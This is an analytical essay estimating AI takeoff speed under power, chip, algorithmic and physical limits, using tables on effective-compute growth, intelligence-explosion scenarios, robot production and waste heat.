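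On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems that help design architectures, generate training data and debug their successors, but notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own. AI agents also control part of the compute used to develop the next models, according to *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026).

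AI can do a growing share of the research without speeding up progress if ideas are getting harder to find. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but that shows how quickly it can finish products, not how quickly capability rises.

AI models show clearer limits when they do research independently. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested models on research without internet access and found large differences between them. The better ones chose more useful experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results more sensibly. None found a fundamentally new method, and the successful ideas all resembled published ones. Progress could still accelerate, because many small improvements can add up, but the lack of new methods would matter if the small improvements ran out.

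AI's judgement about research seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions by Claude and by human researchers during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing experiments well would let AI researchers get more from a fixed amount of experimental compute.

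## How fast progress could go if the power supply grows

A common argument against a fast takeoff is that AI needs gigawatts and power stations take years to build. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a new AI data centre can be running within a year, but its energy infrastructure could take a decade.

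Slow construction would slow a takeoff only if capability can't rise much without more power. The argument therefore depends on both how long it takes to add power and how much of AI's progress requires it.

### Waiting for power

In the United States, the longest wait is often for a grid connection. Before a power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator simulates how it would change the flow of power at peak demand and works out which equipment needs upgrading. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Operators generally take requests in order and charge very little for them, so developers submit speculative requests, or several for the same project in different places. Developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests made since 2000. In Texas, data centre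 requests totalled 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025, although the grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

A developer can avoid this queue by generating its own power. When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site.

Buyers of gas turbines now face a long wait too. Siemens Energy booked 15 gigawatts of orders in a single quarter, and its lead times are three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The company planned to make about 22 gigawatts of turbines a year until 2027, so orders were arriving almost three times as fast as it could fill them. Its competitor GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and is taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116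 GW*).

Manufacturers are expanding supply. An Italian supplier is returning to the U.S. gas turbine market and the three largest makers are expanding, according to Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Siemens Energy also plans to raise its capacity to make transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, by 50 per cent by 2030, or only about 11 per cent a year. Siemens Energy executives think high demand for turbines could last through 2035, according to Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*.

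### Why the delay may be short

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that these bottlenecks will delay data centres by months, not years. American power supply has been flat for decades, but so have real electricity prices, which suggests that people didn't want much more power. AI companies can afford to pay extra to get power sooner, because the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as the power. If a developer spends $10 on chips for every $1 on power, tripling the price of power raises the total from $11 to $13, or by 18 per cent.

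Epoch AI assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. It identifies three main sources:

- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens Energy plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030, though for customers all over the world. Small turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for large, more efficient ones.
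- **Solar.** At the 2024 rate of installation, the United States would add 200 gigawatts in five years. Epoch AI counts this as about 40 gigawatts of supply for data centres, since panels produce nothing at night.
- **Spare capacity.** Grids are large enough for the hottest days and have power to spare the rest of the time. One study found that if new data centres cut their use by 0.25 per cent over the year, at moments of peak demand, existing grids could supply 76 gigawatts of them. Epoch AI warns that this may be optimistic, because nobody has tried it on such a scale.

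The turbine shortage has worsened since Epoch AI published this argument in December 2025. GE Vernova's backlog ran into 2028 at the time, and seven months later the company was taking reservations for 2031. Paying more can move one developer up the queue, but it doesn't immediately produce more turbines, so the cost argument is stronger for a single developer than for the whole industry.

Construction has nevertheless kept up so far, with the capacity of the largest site doubling every ten months. OpenAI's Stargate project will be a harder test, because its capacity would have to roughly triple every year to meet projections. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 gigawatts in operation and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

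Chips may be a tighter constraint than power, and extra power doesn't help a developer that has no chips to use it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, even as Anthropic's spending on computing grew fourfold a year. In a study of how large a national AI project could be, Epoch AI also expected that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips for some time.

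### Growth with and without more power

We can estimate how much a power shortage would slow AI by multiplying the growth rates from earlier sections:

**growth of effective compute = growth of power × growth of FLOP per joule × growth of algorithmic efficiency**

Effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year if power doubles, chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold. If power stops growing but chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rates, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year. Measured in doublings of effective compute, progress is then about a third slower than it would be with power doubling each year.

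The calculation assumes that:

- the length of training runs, the number format, utilisation and the share of power reaching the chips all stay the same;
- the developer can get enough chips and replaces all of them each year;
- algorithms keep improving threefold a year, near the low end of the plausible range, whatever happens to power;
- better algorithms and more operations are interchangeable.

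Replacing every chip at a gigawatt site would cost about $12 billion, because the site holds about 400,000 B200s at $30,000 each. A developer that kept its old chips and had a fixed power supply would get only the threefold gain from algorithms.

The assumption that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on power is also doubtful, since researchers need compute for experiments and some methods help only in large runs. Freezing power cuts the growth of operations from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold a year, which is about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale. In the table, some or all of algorithmic progress also slows to about a third of its former rate.

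| Power | Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth | Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute | Slowdown on a log scale | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly | Any | 3.0 times | 8.4 times | None | 3.2 |
| Frozen | None | 3.0 times | 4.2 times | 33% | 4.8 |
| Frozen | Half | 2.1 times | 2.9 times | 50% | 6.5 |
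| Frozen | All | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 67% | 9.9 |

The last row corresponds to the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in which experiments are the only input to better algorithms. Progress in algorithms wouldn't slow down immediately, because the relation describes long-run growth.

A temporary delay matters much less than a permanent freeze. If power arrives six months late, effective compute is lower by a factor of 1.4 until the developer catches up. With an elasticity of 0.454, that makes the time horizon about 15 per cent shorter.

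The inputs may also understate how fast AI is improving. With elasticities of 0.454 to 0.62, an 8.4-fold yearly rise in effective compute would multiply time horizons by 2.6 to 3.7 a year, but they have recently grown about tenfold a year. Tenfold growth would require effective compute to rise 41- to 159-fold a year. If power contributed only a factor of two to that rise, and algorithmic progress didn't depend on power, freezing power would slow progress by 14 to 19 per cent. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have changed the relation between compute and time horizons, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

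### How much room is left

In March 2025, Forethought estimated that before reaching physical limits, effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude through software, 6 through chip technology, and 5 through producing more chips with energy captured on Earth. It estimated that using all the Sun's energy would allow another 9.

The software estimate starts from the 10²⁹-operation training run mentioned earlier, Forethought's guess for GPT-6. But a gigawatt site full of B200s would take almost nine years to perform that many operations, so the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released in 2026 must have used far fewer. If 10²⁷ operations is closer, the gap between AI and human learning is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total room for software improvement falls from 12 to about 10. The other four to ten orders of magnitude are judgements nobody can yet test.

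Current CMOS technology can provide only about two of the six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip energy efficiency. The rest require a successor to CMOS that comes close to the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Forethought's estimate for energy on Earth multiplies the possible growth in AI's share of electricity by the possible growth in the energy supply. Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. But AI used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, already about 0.5 per cent, so reaching that range would take only a 20- to 60-fold increase. Forethought also assumed that solar power could raise the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold.

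The 3,000-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the land available. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of solar panels needs about 30 square kilometres. Panels covering all of Earth's land, roughly 150 million square kilometres, would produce about 5 million gigawatts at peak. If average output is a fifth of that, they would supply 1,000 terawatts, about 50 times the world's present energy use and 300 times its electricity use. Reaching 3,000 times would take much better panels or covering the oceans too. Multiplying a 50- to 300-fold increase in energy by a 20- to 60-fold increase in AI's share gives three or four orders of magnitude rather than five.

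The nine from space measure total sunlight rather than usable sunlight. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people often predict such projects but rarely work out how hard they would be to build.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve. A software explosion requires only better algorithms. An AI-technology explosion also requires better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion requires AI and robots to build more chips and power plants as well. The last column of the table below converts the room for progress in each into multiples of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues.

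| Kind of explosion | Orders of magnitude of effective compute | Equivalent GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 4 |
| AI-technology | 18 | 7 |
| Full-stack, energy captured on Earth | 23 | 8 |
| Full-stack, all solar energy | 32 | 12 |

The conversion assumes that capability keeps rising with the logarithm of effective compute far beyond the measured range. If it does, even an increase of 12 orders of magnitude adds only a moderate number of steps on this scale, though each step may have very large effects.

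**Software** progress is the fastest kind if the feedback condition holds, because a developer can run a better algorithm on its existing chips. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings. The table extends the previous section's ten-doubling calculation, using the same assumptions.

| Return to research | Time for 40 doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | About 960 years |
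| 1 | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 4.5 years |
| 1.89 | 1.8 years |

Over the full range, a return even slightly below one greatly slows progress, so all the room for improvement could be used up in a few years only if the return stays high through dozens of doublings.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a formal condition for the most extreme outcome. If capability I always grows at a rate of at least a × Iᵖ, where a is a positive constant and p is above one, it becomes infinite within a time of

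**1 ÷ (a × (p − 1) × I₀^(p − 1))**

where I₀ is its starting value. If p is one or less and a stays bounded, capability never becomes infinite in finite time. Jafari and colleagues also show how limits on power, cooling and bandwidth can rule out runaway growth. But a physical ceiling many orders of magnitude above today's systems would still allow very fast progress on the way there.

**AI-technology.** A better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips and a developer has installed them. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, so that FLOP per joule rose 1.96-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, CMOS chips would still take about seven years to gain two orders of magnitude in efficiency. The remaining four orders of magnitude would probably need new kinds of factory too.

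**Full-stack.** The pace depends on how quickly an economy run by robots could copy itself. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this from US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment each one held. The paper assumes that AI can do all human work, including physical work through robots, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

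Growth today is much slower partly because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots would remove that limit. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it until output had grown 20-fold.

The first few years would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. AI's own power supply could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share. Five doublings would take it from 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity to 16 per cent. After that, growth in AI's supply would increasingly depend on growth in total generation.

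At one doubling a year, growth of five orders of magnitude would take about 17 years. Binder expects that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years, so the same growth would take about 33 years.

We can check the early stages against present-day manufacturing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It examines what would happen if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, while people still ran the factories. A new factory takes at best 6 to 9 months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision gears called reducers. The world now makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other product uses them.

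Denain and Rivière conclude that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Reaching Binder's tens of millions of robots within a few years would therefore require somewhat faster growth, perhaps with robots helping to build the factories. Production of single products has grown that fast before. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but no large economy has ever doubled in a year.

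Power plants might multiply faster with designs made for robots. Epoch AI describes separate work by Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double it within weeks. Other writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about machines. Without a working example of such a design, the estimate of about a year is safer because it relies on existing factories and supply chains.

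### Will energy costs stop AI?

*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a forum post from 2020, predicted an AI winter, a period when progress slows and interest fades, as chips approached the Landauer limit. By the post's estimate, a transistor used 1,175 times the Landauer minimum energy each time it switched, and chips would reach the limit in about 20 years, or 10 after allowing for wiring and other losses. Until then, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency would be enough for GPT-4 and perhaps GPT-5. Going further would take new algorithms or a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

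The post's predicted dates, around 2030 to 2040, are still to come, but progress hasn't followed the path it described. OpenAI reached GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026, long before chips had improved a thousandfold. The post assumed that a V100, an older Nvidia chip, did 2.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. A B200 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 40 times as many, partly because it uses simpler arithmetic. Developers made up the difference with much more power and better algorithms. Commenters on the post had expected both, and one cited an OpenAI study in which the training compute needed for an image-recognition task fell 44-fold in seven years.

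The post's figures also suggest that energy was a minor cost. It put the electricity for training GPT-3 at $350,000, or 7 per cent of the computing's $5 million market price. For the gigawatt run, 100 days of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $190 million to $480 million. Epoch AI uses $30 billion as a rough cost of building a gigawatt of data centres.

Energy costs could matter more once chips stop becoming more efficient, especially if chips also get cheaper. Progress would then slow but continue. If power doubled each year, algorithms improved threefold a year and FLOP per joule stayed constant, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, which is 16 per cent slower on a logarithmic scale than 8.4-fold growth.

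### Waste heat

All the energy a data centre uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main limit on AI in the coming decades will be how much heat Earth can release into space. They count only energy from fossil and nuclear fuels as new heat, because solar and wind power redirect energy the planet already receives from the Sun.

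Waste heat from energy use would warm the planet by about 0.6°C if it reached 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, before effects such as extra water vapour amplified the warming. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space, and radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. One per cent is 1,200 terawatts, about 60 times the world's present energy use and 40,000 times the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025.

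If AI's power doubled every year, it would reach 1,200 terawatts after about 15 years. Growth may be much slower. Works in Progress cites a projection of 100 gigawatts by 2030, and at the growth rate that implies, reaching that level would take about 44 years. Zhu and Zhu warn that the climate could change abruptly at a lower power level than a simple calculation suggests, but their equations don't give a number for it.

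Waste heat therefore wouldn't prevent the next several tenfold increases in AI's power, but it would limit how far a full-stack explosion on Earth could go on nuclear or fossil energy. That would favour solar power or moving data centres into space. Cooling is difficult in space, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Zhu and Zhu expect that large orbital data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

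They don't conclude that AI should stop growing. They argue that AI could save more energy than it uses, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, but they warn that people might use the saved energy for still more computing.

### What each view implies for takeoff

Each view of how energy relates to capability implies a different takeoff speed and depends on a premise that could be wrong.

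| View | Implication for takeoff speed | Premise that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is proportional to energy, and little else raises it | Capability grows only as fast as power; at most it doubles each year on the recent trend | Chips and algorithms have almost no room to improve |
| With fixed technology, capability rises less than proportionally with energy | More power alone gives a slow takeoff; doubling it yearly lengthens time horizons by about 37% a year | The measured elasticity of about 0.45 holds in much larger runs |
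| Algorithms improve independently of power | A power freeze slows progress by about a third, or less if algorithms improve faster | Researchers can find and use better methods without more compute |
| Algorithms need growing compute | A power freeze slows progress by half to two thirds, so takeoff largely follows construction | Extra thinking can't replace large experiments |
| Better software speeds up software research | Takeoff could last a few years or less on fixed power | The return to research stays high enough through dozens of doublings |
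| Robots build chips and power plants | Physical capacity doubles every year or two after a slower start | AI can do nearly all physical work, and owners reinvest most of the output |
| Energy costs or waste heat stop progress | Takeoff stalls before AI goes far beyond human level | Efficiency gains run out, and developers can't obtain or afford much more power |
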